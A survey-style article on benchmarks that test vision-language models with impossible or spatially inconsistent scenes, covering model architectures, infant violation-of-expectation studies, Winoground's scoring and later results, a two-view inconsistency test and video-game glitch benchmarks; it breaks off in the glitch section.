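# Impossible scenes as tests of vision-language models: Winoground, physical-commonsense benchmarks and the dispute over what their scores mean

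## Vision-language models and tests built from impossible scenes

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images or video together with text. Given a photograph of a kitchen, one kind of model scores how well the caption "a mug on a table" fits it. Another kind writes an answer to a question such as "What is on the table?" To test whether these models have any grasp of space and solid objects, researchers often use scenes that could not exist, such as a mug sunk halfway through a solid table, or pairs of scenes that differ only in how the objects are arranged. Most people find such tests easy, but many models have scored close to chance level, the score random answers would get, and researchers disagree about why.

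### How the models take in a picture

A contrastive encoder scores how well an image and a caption match. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built at OpenAI. CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector *u* and the caption vector *v*:

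$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It reaches 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls to 0 when they stand at right angles.

The two networks learn together from 400 million images and their accompanying text on the internet. At each training step, the system takes 32,768 true pairs and scores every possible pairing of their images and texts, about a billion in all. It then adjusts both networks so that the true pairs score higher and the false ones lower. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict each caption word by word, but learning only to match captions with images took much less computation.

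Because image and caption are combined only in the final multiplication in this design, the score can reflect which object is on top only if the image's one vector already encodes it. Training puts little pressure on the model to encode arrangement. It can usually match a kitchen photograph to the right caption among 32,768 by registering a mug and a table, since few of the other captions will mention either.

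Multimodal language models write answers, and Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical three-part design. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector of features for each. A small network, the merger, compresses every two-by-two block of these vectors into one "visual token", a vector the same size as those the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model takes the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and writes its answer token by token. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors sit in the language model's input like any other token. To fit the parts together, Qwen Team first trained the merger alone, with the encoder and the language model frozen, and then trained all three together on about a trillion tokens.

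The two kinds of model are more closely related than this suggests. Qwen3-VL's vision encoder began as SigLIP 2, a contrastive encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL's first went through CLIP-style training. A weakness in the contrastive encoder can therefore carry over into the model that writes answers, although later joint training may repair some of it.

Some recent models have no vision encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and projects them directly into the language model with one matrix multiplication. The model also adds coordinates to record each patch's position. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes this model and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight encoder-free models to handle text, audio and images at once.

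In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) shuffled the patches of images to measure what a pretrained encoder contributes, which matters for spatial tests. On five of six types of image, the encoder helped a small language model predict the accompanying text only when the patches were in their proper places. When they were shuffled, the model did about equally well without it. The encoder's advantage therefore came from the picture's layout, but it helped mostly with reading printed text, which is very different from recognizing that a mug rests on a table. The Gemma model had learned much of this layout information without an encoder.

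### Physical commonsense and its principles

Physical commonsense is everyday knowledge of how objects behave. Psychologists often call it intuitive physics. Nobody needs an equation to know that a mug will fall if the hand holding it lets go. Tests of models mostly draw on five principles, the first four of which Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, define for their video benchmark (a standard set of test items):

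- Permanence: an object goes on existing when it is out of sight. A mug behind a cereal box is still there.
- Unchanging shape, or immutability: an object keeps its form and structure. A mug does not come out from behind the box as a bowl.
- Continuity: an object moves along an unbroken path. A mug cannot vanish at one end of the table and turn up at the other.
- Solidity: two solid objects cannot occupy the same space at the same time. A mug cannot pass through a tabletop.
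- Support: an object stays up only if something holds it up.

Support differs from the rest in two ways that matter for writing test items. *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) sets out the "core knowledge" hypothesis, on which solidity and continuity are innate or emerge very early in infancy, while the knowledge that unsupported things fall may come from long experience. Support is also a matter of degree. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) reports that by about 6.5 months, infants expect a box to stay put if at least half of its underside rests on something, but that they don't allow for a lopsided box whose heavier end hangs over the edge until about 13 months. A mug that sinks a centimetre into a tabletop violates solidity, but a mug that juts a centimetre over the edge violates nothing, and the point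 at which it should tip depends on its shape and weight. The clearest violations of support therefore show an object hanging in empty air.

### Unusual, impossible and inconsistent scenes

Strange-looking scenes can test different things. A small table standing on an upturned mug is unusual but possible, since anyone could photograph it with a sturdy mug and a doll's-house table. A mug sunk through a solid tabletop is physically impossible, because two solid objects can't occupy the same space. A third kind of scene is geometrically inconsistent, and it takes two pictures to show. In the first photograph, a mug's handle points at the camera. The photographer then walks a quarter of the way round the table and takes a second, in which everything has turned accordingly except the mug, whose handle still points at the camera. Each picture looks ordinary by itself, but no motionless scene could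 have produced both.

Benchmarks do not always separate impossible scenes from improbable ones. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraSense, a set of 4,698 questions about computer-generated images that show five kinds of oddity. One kind is physical impossibility, such as a full glass of water floating in mid-air. Two of the other examples, a wooden boat in a bathroom and a black banana, are merely improbable, and overripe bananas do turn black. The last two, a cat that towers over city buildings and a burning ice cube, are also impossible, but the benchmark lists them under size and state instead of physics. A model can answer correctly about the boat by reporting what the picture shows, even though the scene is unlikely. The floating glass allows a harder question, whether the scene breaks a physical rule, which a model could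 get wrong even if it described the glass correctly.

*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) introduces paired still images in which the impossibility may involve mechanics (support and contact), a shadow, a reflection or the order in which objects hide one another.

Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, found an easy way to produce inconsistent scenes. They take three views of the same indoor scene and choose an object visible in all of them, such as a chair. They erase the chair from the second view, fill in the background, and paste in the chair as it appears in the third view. The first view and the altered second view form the test pair, and the task is to name the object that does not fit. The answer depends on assuming that nothing moved between the two shots, since otherwise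 someone might have turned the chair.

### Why testers use such scenes, and what a minimal pair adds

Photographs and captions mostly show the usual case. Lin and colleagues give the example of camels, which pictures often show in a desert. A model that has learned this pattern can answer "desert" when asked where the camel lives, whether or not it uses the picture. A model can also improve during training while making little use of images. In one run by Ge and colleagues, a model's error in predicting the text that goes with document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats (a unit of prediction error), but replacing the image with plain grey never raised the error by more than 0.11, so nearly all of the improvement came from knowing language better.

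Odd scenes make it harder for a model to guess the usual answer, but if every scene in a test is odd, a model can score well by always choosing the strange answer. *TRAVL* (2025) reports a similar bias in an earlier video benchmark. The benchmark's multiple-choice questions offered four implausible answers for each plausible one, which made models more likely to choose an implausible one even when no video was shown. The wording of a question can also give the answer away. Lin and colleagues cite "What color is the green tiger in the image?" as the kind of question their human reviewers had to remove.

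A minimal pair, two test items that differ only in the feature under test, deals with both kinds of guess. For example, one photograph might show "a mug on a table" and another "a table on a mug", with the same mug and the same miniature table in both. A model that ignored the pictures and always chose the first caption, because mugs are usually on tables, would get nearly full marks on a hundred ordinary kitchen photographs. On the pair, it would get one picture right and the other wrong, which is the average result of coin-flipping, and it would score zero if the scoring rule gave credit only when both were right. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) made this format well known with captions such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and its reverse, which uses the same words to put the cart in the tree.

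The same method works for solidity. In one picture the mug's base rests on the tabletop, and in the other the mug has sunk halfway into it. The mug, the table, the light and the camera position stay the same. A model that always answers "yes" when asked whether the scene could exist gets one picture right and one wrong, as does a model that always answers "no".

Paired items have to match in their objects as well as their words. Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, pair "beetroot in a bin" with "no beetroot in a bin", and their second photograph still contains the beetroot, lying outside the bin. If it contained no beetroot, a model could solve the item by checking for beetroot. Pairing does not remove every shortcut. An impossible picture has to come from an editing program, an image generator or a 3D renderer, and *Do Vision Models Learn Physical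 Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* notes that such tools may leave traces. If only the sunken mug has a smudged edge, a model could solve the item by detecting the smudge.

### Violation of expectation

The practice of comparing matched possible and impossible events comes from research on infants, who cannot answer questions. The psychologist Jean Piaget had concluded that babies lack object permanence until about nine months because younger babies do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth. But searching takes planning and coordinated movement, so a baby might know where the toy is and still fail. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) instead measured how long babies looked, which did not require them to search.

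They first let 21 infants, about five months old, watch a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. Then they placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box, touched it at 120 degrees and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, seemed to pass through the space the box occupied, and revealed the box intact on its return. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. Novelty alone would not explain this, because the 120-degree swing was the new movement. To test whether the infants simply preferred wide swings, the experimenters repeated the test with the box beside the screen's path, where both swings were possible, and the preference disappeared.

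Hood and colleagues describe a later experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues that comes closest to the mug and the table. Four-month-olds watched an object drop behind a screen to the floor of a small stage. The experimenters then added a solid shelf above the floor and dropped the object again. When they removed the screen, the infants looked longer if the object lay on the floor under the shelf than if it lay on top of the shelf, even though it had landed on the floor before.

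Margoni and colleagues add two findings that also apply to pictures. First, an explanation can cancel the effect. Infants look longer when a tall toy rabbit passes behind a screen without appearing in the screen's high window, but not if they have already seen that there are two rabbits, one for each side. A picture of a sunken mug can be explained in a similar way, since half a mug glued to the tabletop would look much the same. Second, infants also look longer at some possible events. At seven and a half months, they are surprised by a box balanced on the middle third of its underside, because their rule about support is still too strict. For this reason, psychologists now speak of "expected" and "unexpected" events. The method reveals what a subject expects, whether or not the expectation is correct, and researchers still debate what longer looking shows about an infant's understanding.

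Researchers cannot measure looking time in a model, so they use other measures. For a model that predicts the next stretch of a video, they measure the prediction error and treat a larger error as greater surprise. They usually ask a multimodal language model directly whether the events in the video are plausible. Bordes and colleagues use both measures on sets of four videos in which the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight on along a clear path, but not if a brick is in the way. Prediction error, like looking time, requires no explicit judgment, whereas a written answer also depends on how the model interprets the question and what it puts into words.

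### Four readings of the results

Researchers have interpreted the scores from these tests in four ways. One interpretation is that low scores show the models lack knowledge of space and objects that people have. Another is that the tests understate the models' abilities because of strict scoring rules, ambiguous items or the form of the questions. A third is that the tests overstate those abilities because models can use shortcuts to answer correctly. The fourth is that the models' internal activations contain information that something in the scene is wrong, but their answers do not reflect it.

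## How Winoground works and what it measures

Winoground set the pattern for testing whether vision-language models register how a scene is arranged. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and the model must match each caption to its image. None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested in 2022 could do this reliably. Scores have since risen a long way, but the items test a mixture of skills that does not include noticing that a scene is impossible.

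### Where the items came from

The idea for Winoground comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense for language models named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Its best-known item is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about councils and protests to tell who "they" are. A program that always picks the first noun gets one version right and the other wrong.

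Winoground keeps the twin sentences and gives each one a picture. Four annotators with experience in vision-and-language research and computational linguistics wrote the captions and searched the stock library of Getty Images for photographs to fit them. Three of their items are plainly spatial:

- "the tree is in the shopping cart" and its reverse
- "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug"
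- "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants"

The annotators sorted the items by what the two captions swap. In 141 items they swap objects, as with the mug and the grass. In 233 they swap a relation or a property, as in "a person sits and a dog stands" and its reverse. The other 26 swap both, often by turning a noun into a verb or an adjective ("it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire"). Some items also have tags for their pictures. Of these, 41 require the viewer to interpret a symbolic depiction such as a child's drawing, 31 use two photographs from the same series, and 24 depend on a non-literal or preferred reading of the caption.

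An item qualified if the annotators preferred the intended pairings to the crossed ones, so the wrong caption could be partly true of a picture. In one item, "The kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" is true of both photographs, although the child looks at someone through the glass in one and only holds it in the other.

### Three scores from four numbers

For each item, the model gives four numbers, one for every combination of image and caption. Let $s_{ij}$ be its score for image *i* with caption *j*, where caption 1 belongs to image 1 and caption 2 to image 2. The text score measures whether the model picks the right caption for each image:

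$$\text{text} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ s_{11} > s_{12} \ \text{ and } \ s_{22} > s_{21}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The image score measures whether it picks the right image for each caption:

$$\text{image} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ s_{11} > s_{21} \ \text{ and } \ s_{22} > s_{12}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The group score is 1 only if both of these are 1. That amounts to requiring both correct pairs to outscore both wrong ones:

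$$\text{group} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \min(s_{11}, s_{22}) > \max(s_{12}, s_{21}), \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Published scores are the percentage of the 400 items that earn a 1, so each item counts for a quarter of a percentage point. Thrush and colleagues added the group score because an earlier analysis of the Winograd challenge found that marking twin sentences separately overstates a model's performance.

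Suppose that caption 1 is "a mug on a table", caption 2 is "a table on a mug", and a model gives these scores:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Image 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The text score compares numbers along each row. Image 1 scores higher with its own caption (0.90 against 0.60), but image 2 scores higher with the wrong one (0.80 against 0.70), so the text score is 0. The image score compares numbers down each column. Caption 1 scores higher with image 1 (0.90 against 0.80) and caption 2 with image 2 (0.70 against 0.60), so the image score is 1. The group score is 0 because it requires both the text and image scores to be 1.

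This model is biased towards caption 1 whatever the picture shows, perhaps because mugs are usually on tables. The bias doesn't affect the image score, which only compares scores for the same caption. Similarly, a bias towards one picture would affect the image score but not the text score. Either bias can make the model fail the group score. However, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose a different rule that would count this item as correct because the right pairs have the higher total.

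### What random answers would score

If the four numbers are random, each comparison is correct half the time. The two comparisons in the text score share no numbers, so both are correct a quarter of the time, and the same is true of the image score. An item passes the group score when the two correct pairs have the two highest numbers. The four numbers can fall in 24 equally likely orders, and 4 of these pass, because the two correct pairs can be in either order and so can the two wrong pairs. The chance level for the group score is therefore 1/6, or 16.67%.

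A model that scores each caption-image pair at random has a 1/6 chance of passing both the text and image tests. The chance is higher than 1/4 times 1/4, or 1/16, because the two tests use the same four numbers, so a random model that passes one will pass the other two times in three. The chance is 1/16 for a model that guesses the answers to four separate questions, two about captions and two about images. Published tables mix up these figures. *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 16.67% beside a model that picked options. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) gives 6.3% for models that scored each pair.

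A model can also score below chance without systematically preferring the wrong matches. If it ignored word order completely, it would give both captions the same score with any given picture. Neither caption could then beat the other, and the model would get 0 on all three measures, whereas random scores are sometimes right by luck. A model that strongly favoured one picture, whatever the caption, would also get close to 0 on the image and group scores.

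### The results of 2022

Thrush and colleagues tested 12 models, some in several versions. The best text score was 38.00, from a model called UNITER, against a chance level of 25. The best image score was 20.50 and the best group score was 14.50, both below chance. CLIP, the contrastive encoder, scored 30.75 for text, 10.50 for images and 8.00 for the group. Crowdworkers, who judged one image and one caption at a time, scored 89.50, 88.50 and 85.50, in the same order. Only the larger version of a model called ViLLA got the item with the lightbulb and the plants right, by a margin of 0.00013.

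CLIP's group score of 8.00 means it got 32 of the 400 items right. Ten of those were among the 26 items that mix both kinds of swap, where the two captions are often about quite different things, such as a fire truck and a truck fire. Of the 141 items that swap only objects, such as the mug in the grass, it got nine right. CLIP seems to have done best where it could match a picture to a topic.

Most of the models scored zero on the items whose photographs came from the same series, with the same people, background and light. Thrush and colleagues infer that the models were choosing one image regardless of the caption, or one caption regardless of the image, possibly because their image encoders did not distinguish the similar photographs. People got 91% of these items right.

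Excluding CLIP and FLAVA, models trained on more images tended to have higher group scores, with a correlation of 0.75. Those two were left out as outliers because they had by far the most training data. CLIP had trained on about 200 times as many images as VinVL, the model with the best group score, but got little more than half as many items right.

### How scores have risen since

Contrastive encoders' scores have barely improved. Zhu and colleagues report group scores of 7.25 for a later version of CLIP and 10.25 and 13.00 for two sizes of SigLIP, still below chance. Developers of new training methods for such encoders still use Winoground. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports smaller gains on it than on another hard benchmark.

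The rise came from multimodal language models. These don't produce a matching score by default, so researchers have had to adapt the test. Wu and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4V either one image with both captions or one caption with both images, and told it to choose. It got a group score of 39.25. When they asked it to describe the relevant parts of the image before choosing, the score rose to 58.75, and most of the gain came from choosing between images. The descriptions added no information that wasn't in the pictures, so GPT-4V must have been able to get more from the pictures than it used when answering directly.

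Zhu and colleagues stayed closer to the original procedure with GPT-4.1. They scored each image-caption pair by the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the image showed the caption, which gives one number per pair, as CLIP does. GPT-4.1 reached a group score of 69.75. This score is more comparable to CLIP's 8.00 than GPT-4V's is, because GPT-4V could compare the two captions side by side and neither CLIP nor GPT-4.1 could.

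| Model | Text | Image | Group | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 | Thrush and colleagues |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 | Thrush and colleagues |
| GPT-4V | 69.25 | 46.25 | 39.25 | Wu and colleagues |
| GPT-4V, describing first | 75.25 | 68.75 | 58.75 | Wu and colleagues |
| Molmo-7B | 62.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | Bhattacharya |
| Molmo-7B, further trained on confusable captions | 66.8 | 66.3 | 54.8 | Bhattacharya |
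| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 69.75 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 74.5 | 72.0 | 62.8 | Bhattacharya |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with filtered relations | 76.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | Bhattacharya |
| Crowdworkers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 | Thrush and colleagues |

In Bhattacharya's result from March 2026, a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, scored 62.8 on its own and 66.0 with help. For the higher score, Bhattacharya's program first extracted the relations in each caption (such as "tree, in, cart"). The model then picked the relations that held in the picture and used only those to decide whether the caption matched. The gain is 13 items out of 400. Sampling error at this level is about four and a half points either way, so neither that gain nor the gap between 66.0 and GPT-4.1's 69.75 means much. Bhattacharya also describes the scoring in two ways, once as a cosine like CLIP's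 and once as the probability of "yes", which makes the comparison with GPT-4.1 even less reliable.

Qwen3-VL's vision encoder began as SigLIP 2, a close relative of the encoders that score around 10 when they match captions by themselves. One likely explanation for Qwen3-VL's higher score is that the features of individual patches record the arrangement well enough, but much of it is lost when a contrastive encoder compresses the whole image into a single vector. Joint training also changed Qwen3-VL's encoder, which may account for some of the difference. Adding a language model is not enough to ensure a high score. SmolVLM, a multimodal language model with only 256 million parameters, scored 7.25 in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

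Bhattacharya altered the captions to find out what Qwen3-VL relied on. Masking the subjects and objects cut the group score from 62.8 to 22.3, while exchanging subject and object cut it to 43.0. On the item with the tree and the cart, the exchange turns each caption into the other, so a model that follows word order should now get it wrong. On many other items, the exchange does not produce the other caption. For example, "A brown dog is on a white couch" becomes "a white couch is on a brown dog", and the colours still identify the right photograph. The drop shows that word order affects the model's answers, but not how consistently the model follows it.

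GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its score of 69.75 is a poor guide to the abilities of the best models of late 2026. Zhu and colleagues chose it because it was the newest GPT model they could use that returned the probabilities behind its answers, which GPT-5 did not do at the time. A test that needs a score for every image-caption pair is hard to run on a model that returns only text. Forced choice is the obvious substitute, but it changes both the task and the score expected by chance.

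Scores from different papers also need care because papers don't always define or name them the same way. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) defines the group score as the average of the text and image scores. By that definition, CLIP would score 20.6 instead of 8.00, and GPT-4V with descriptions would score 72.0 instead of 58.75. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, use the original group score but swap the names of the text and image scores.

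### What the items leave out

Winoground's pictures are mostly stock photographs, so nearly everything in them could happen. Many are still odd, and Diwan and colleagues count 56 items with at least one highly unusual or unrealistic image. The model only has to pick the caption that fits, not judge whether the scene is possible. It could therefore get all 400 items right and still fail to recognize that a mug can't be sunk halfway through a table.

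Few of the items are purely about space. Wu and colleagues sorted them by the skill involved and counted 47 that test colour, 27 number, 24 size or amount, and 16 the order of events ("the coffee is poured before it is ground"). Another 16 involve spatial relations from the point of view of an object in the picture, such as which side of a person something is on. That last count leaves out simpler spatial items like the mug in the grass, but a model's total score still depends mostly on non-spatial items. In its best setting, GPT-4V chose the right captions for 40 of the 47 colour items but only 9 of the 16 from an object's point of view. Sixteen items are too few for a precise measurement, though the gap is in the direction one would expect if spatial relations were harder.

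A high score doesn't guarantee that a model can handle word order, because some items depend on other knowledge, such as knowing that "it starts with Z and ends with A" can describe a zebra. Diwan and colleagues judged that 171 of the 400 items test word order and meaning without posing another difficulty.

The pairs are also less minimal than they look. The two captions use the same words in a different order, but the photographs usually differ in more than what the captions describe. For example, the mug in the grass and the mug with grass in it are different mugs in different places. Only the 31 items whose two photographs come from the same series come close to holding everything else fixed. The models of 2022 did worst on those items, which suggests that the extra differences between photographs made the rest of the test easier for them.

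### What later tests took over

Later benchmarks reused the two-by-two layout, in which no single caption or picture is enough to determine the answer. MMVP-VLM, ColorSwap and Hoehing and colleagues' pairs, which show a beetroot in or beside a bin, all use this layout and the same group score. Scores depend heavily on what differs within the pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 91.08 on ColorSwap, which swaps the colours of objects, and 68.15 on MMVP-VLM, where the pictures differ in visual details that CLIP tends to miss.

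Tests of impossible scenes usually drop the second caption. They show a possible picture and an impossible one and ask the same question about both, such as whether the scene could exist. Like Winoground, they use matched pairs, and the stricter versions also give credit only if the model gets both pictures right. The chance level depends on the format. A model that answers "yes" or "no" at random for each picture gets both right a quarter of the time, while one that only has to rate the possible picture above the impossible one succeeds half the time by guessing.

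When a test asks only one question, its pictures must be matched as closely as Winoground's captions are. Stock photographs are too loosely matched for this, so such tests use 3D renderers and image editors. IntPhys 2 also crosses motions with settings in its sets of four videos, as Winoground crosses captions with images.

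## The case for a real gap: still pictures

Many researchers treat low scores on impossible scenes as evidence of a real gap in understanding. They think a model that describes a scene well but can't tell that it could not exist has learned how scenes look, but not how they fit together. Khangaonkar and colleagues expected multimodal language models to describe single pictures in detail but miss contradictions between two pictures of the same room, which would suggest "only surface-level 3D visual understanding". A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), attributes errors of this kind to "fundamental failures of current models". Pyo and Chiang, in *Where’s the Chicken?*, note that poor spatial understanding has persisted even as models and their training data have grown enormously. They infer that the problem comes from the models' architecture and training objective, not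 just the data.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who knows how solid objects fit together in space can tell when a clear picture shows an arrangement that couldn't exist.
2. Models often can't tell, even on pictures where people can.
3. These failures have no other cause, such as overlooking an object or misunderstanding the question.
4. Models therefore lack some of the spatial knowledge that people have.

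The first premise is hard to deny for a mug sunk halfway into a table. The second needs a comparison with people, which most of the tests below lack. The third is the most contentious, partly because models do not always describe odd pictures well, and a model that misdescribes a floating glass may never judge whether a glass can float. Lin and colleagues mostly ask what a strange image shows, such as an object's colour or the number of objects. The best commercial model they tested answered about 60% of their questions correctly, against 96.04% for people.

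### A chair seen from the wrong angle

The best evidence from still pictures is the two-view test by Khangaonkar and colleagues, in which a chair in one view of a room is replaced by the same chair seen from another camera position. The views come from Hypersim, a collection of computer-rendered indoor scenes that look much like photographs and include an exact outline of every object.

A program makes the swap, using only objects that fill 5 to 10% of the image. In the second of the scene's three views, it erases a rectangle around the object and uses an inpainting model (an image model that completes missing regions) to fill the hole. It then scales the replacement from the third view to the original's size and pastes it in the original's position. It also restores any other objects that the rectangle covered, so a lamp in front of the chair stays in front. The main thing wrong with the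 pasted chair is therefore its angle.

The program produced more than 10,000 pairs. The researchers inspected them by hand and kept 615, one or two from each scene. Letters label up to 26 objects in the first view, and the model or person taking the test must name the letter of the object that doesn't fit the second view. A model gains nothing by always answering that something is wrong, as it might on a yes-or-no question. Random guesses would be right 7.9% of the time.

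People chose the right object in 84.8% of the pairs. The best model, GPT-5, scored 34.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29.4% and Qwen3-VL 8B at 27.6%. SpaceQwen, a small model with extra training in spatial reasoning, scored only 18.2%, and Gemma 3 12B scored 8.5%, barely above chance. Even a weighted vote among all the models scored 35.0%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

More reasoning did not help. GPT-5 scored 34.2% at low reasoning effort, 31.4% at medium and 30.2% at high. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed between 28.9% and 29.4%, and the version of Qwen3-VL 8B that reasons at length scored 25.2%, slightly below the ordinary version. With 615 pairs, GPT-5's decline could be sampling error, but none of the three models showed any sign of improvement. This makes it less likely that they had the necessary information but reasoned too little to use it. Perhaps the visual features don't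 record the chair's angle precisely enough for written reasoning to recover it.

Scores on unaltered pairs make the result more complicated. Khangaonkar and colleagues also ran the test with the original second view, which contains no inconsistency at all, and counted how often the models named the object that the program would have replaced:

| | Altered pairs (%) | Unaltered pairs (%) | Difference |
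|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | 34.2 | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 29.4 | 15.3 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.6 | 22.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 4.0 |

All four models beat the 7.9% chance level even when there was no inconsistency to find. Khangaonkar and colleagues suspect that the models' guesses share a bias with the program's choice of objects. The program favours fairly large objects that stay in view, and a model that guesses by naming something prominent will often pick the same one. The fairer baseline for Qwen3-VL 8B is therefore 22.0%, so the inconsistency itself helped it very little. GPT-5 detected a fair number of the inconsistencies, though far fewer than people did.

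### Where the models failed

People's accuracy varied little with distance or lighting. It stayed between 83.3% and 87.3% for near, middling and distant objects, and rose only from 82.3% in dark scenes to 86.8% in bright ones. GPT-5 at low effort scored 27.3% on close objects and 45.4% on distant ones. In the full results, ten of the 20 models and effort settings did better on distant objects than on close ones, nine did worse and one scored the same, though Khangaonkar and colleagues write that most models did better on the distant ones. The leading models tended to do best in medium light.

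The kind of object mattered more. Qwen3-VL 8B found 66.7% of the misplaced lamps but none of the floor mats or tables, and GPT-5 found 61.3% of the framed pictures but only 14.6% of the sofas. Some of these categories are small, but the spread is hard to explain if the models have a general grasp of how two views of a room fit together, because that should apply to sofas as much as to pictures. The models also tended to fail on the same pairs but choose different wrong objects. Khangaonkar and colleagues conclude that the models don't share one coherent misreading of the scene.

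They also split the pairs by whether the pasted object looks stable. If the third camera was tilted relative to the second, the pasted chair leans, sometimes with two legs in the air. People found 86.3% of objects that leaned by more than five degrees and 80.1% of the others, while GPT-5 found 35.3% and 30.4%. The averages imply that about three quarters of the pairs contain a leaning object. In many of these, a careful viewer might find the fault from the second picture alone. GPT-5 still missed nearly two thirds of the leaning objects, so combining views wasn't its only difficulty.

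*Same Space or Not* (2026) makes the multi-view task harder. With only two views, a model can detect an inconsistency but cannot tell which view is wrong. Each of the test's 1,000 items shows several views, exactly one of which conflicts with the rest, and the model has to identify that view and justify its choice with evidence from the others.

Khangaonkar and colleagues also tried a task in which the model did not have to find the fault. They gave GPT-4o the original and altered pairs as if they were frames from two videos, along with a caption of the room, and compared how strongly it agreed that each video matched the caption. The original pair scored higher 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because the question was about the contents of the room, and the caption still fits when a chair is at an odd angle.

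Training helped much more than reasoning. After training on pairs made by the same program, Qwen3-VL 4B's score on new scenes rose from 24.7% to 69.2%. This is evidence against Pyo and Chiang's suggestion that architecture is part of the problem, at least for this task, although the training objective could still be a cause. The model's scores on other tests of depth and multiple views rose by only about two points, so it may have learned this particular task more than geometry in general.

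### Glitches in video games

Video games supply impossible pictures that nobody designed as tests. A programming error can leave a character stuck inside a piece of furniture or a rifle hanging in the air. *GlitchBench* (Taesiri, Feng and colleagues, 2023) contains 593 screenshots of such glitches from 205 games, most of them from clips that players had posted on Reddit, and 330 ordinary screenshots. In 422 of the glitches, something violates physics, for example by floating, passing through a solid surface or falling beneath the game's terrain. The rest include distorted bodies and missing textures. The researchers kept only glitches they thought a person could detect in a single frame, but they report no human score.

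They asked 11 models two open questions, "What is unusual about this image?" and "What is wrong with this image?", and had another language model compare each answer with a short description of the glitch. OpenAI's GPT-4V averaged 43.4%, the highest score, followed by LLaVA-1.5 13B with 35.5%. The models did best on obvious violations such as a flying car and worst on twisted limbs and impossible poses.

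The researchers also asked the models to describe each image in detail. GPT-4V's descriptions mentioned the glitch 64.9% of the time, so it sometimes described a glitch without identifying it as one. When asked what was wrong with a screenshot of rain falling inside a building, GPT-4V answered that nothing was inherently wrong and remarked on the unusual red of Batman's suit, although its description of the scene can mention rain. Taesiri and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V picks up many details but has trouble focusing on the unusual ones.

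A real gap would produce this pattern, but the wording of the question had nearly as large an effect. GPT-4V scored 57.2% when asked what was "unusual" and 29.5% when asked what was "wrong". Its knowledge of physics was the same for both questions, so at least part of the lower score reflects how it interpreted "wrong". The gap between the "unusual" question and the free descriptions is only 7.7 points.

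Two years later, *VideoGameQA-Bench* (Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues, 2025) asked models the simpler question of whether a screenshot contained a glitch. Half of the 1,000 screenshots did. GPT-4o got 82.8% right and GPT-4.1 81.3%. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 43.4%, because random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce a correct description of a glitch.

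GPT-4o caught 83.6% of the glitches but also raised false alarms on 17.8% of the clean screenshots. In ordinary play, glitches are rare. If 5% of frames contain one, as Taesiri and colleagues suppose, the share of GPT-4o's alarms that are correct would be:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.836}{0.05 \times 0.836 + 0.95 \times 0.178} \approx 0.20$$

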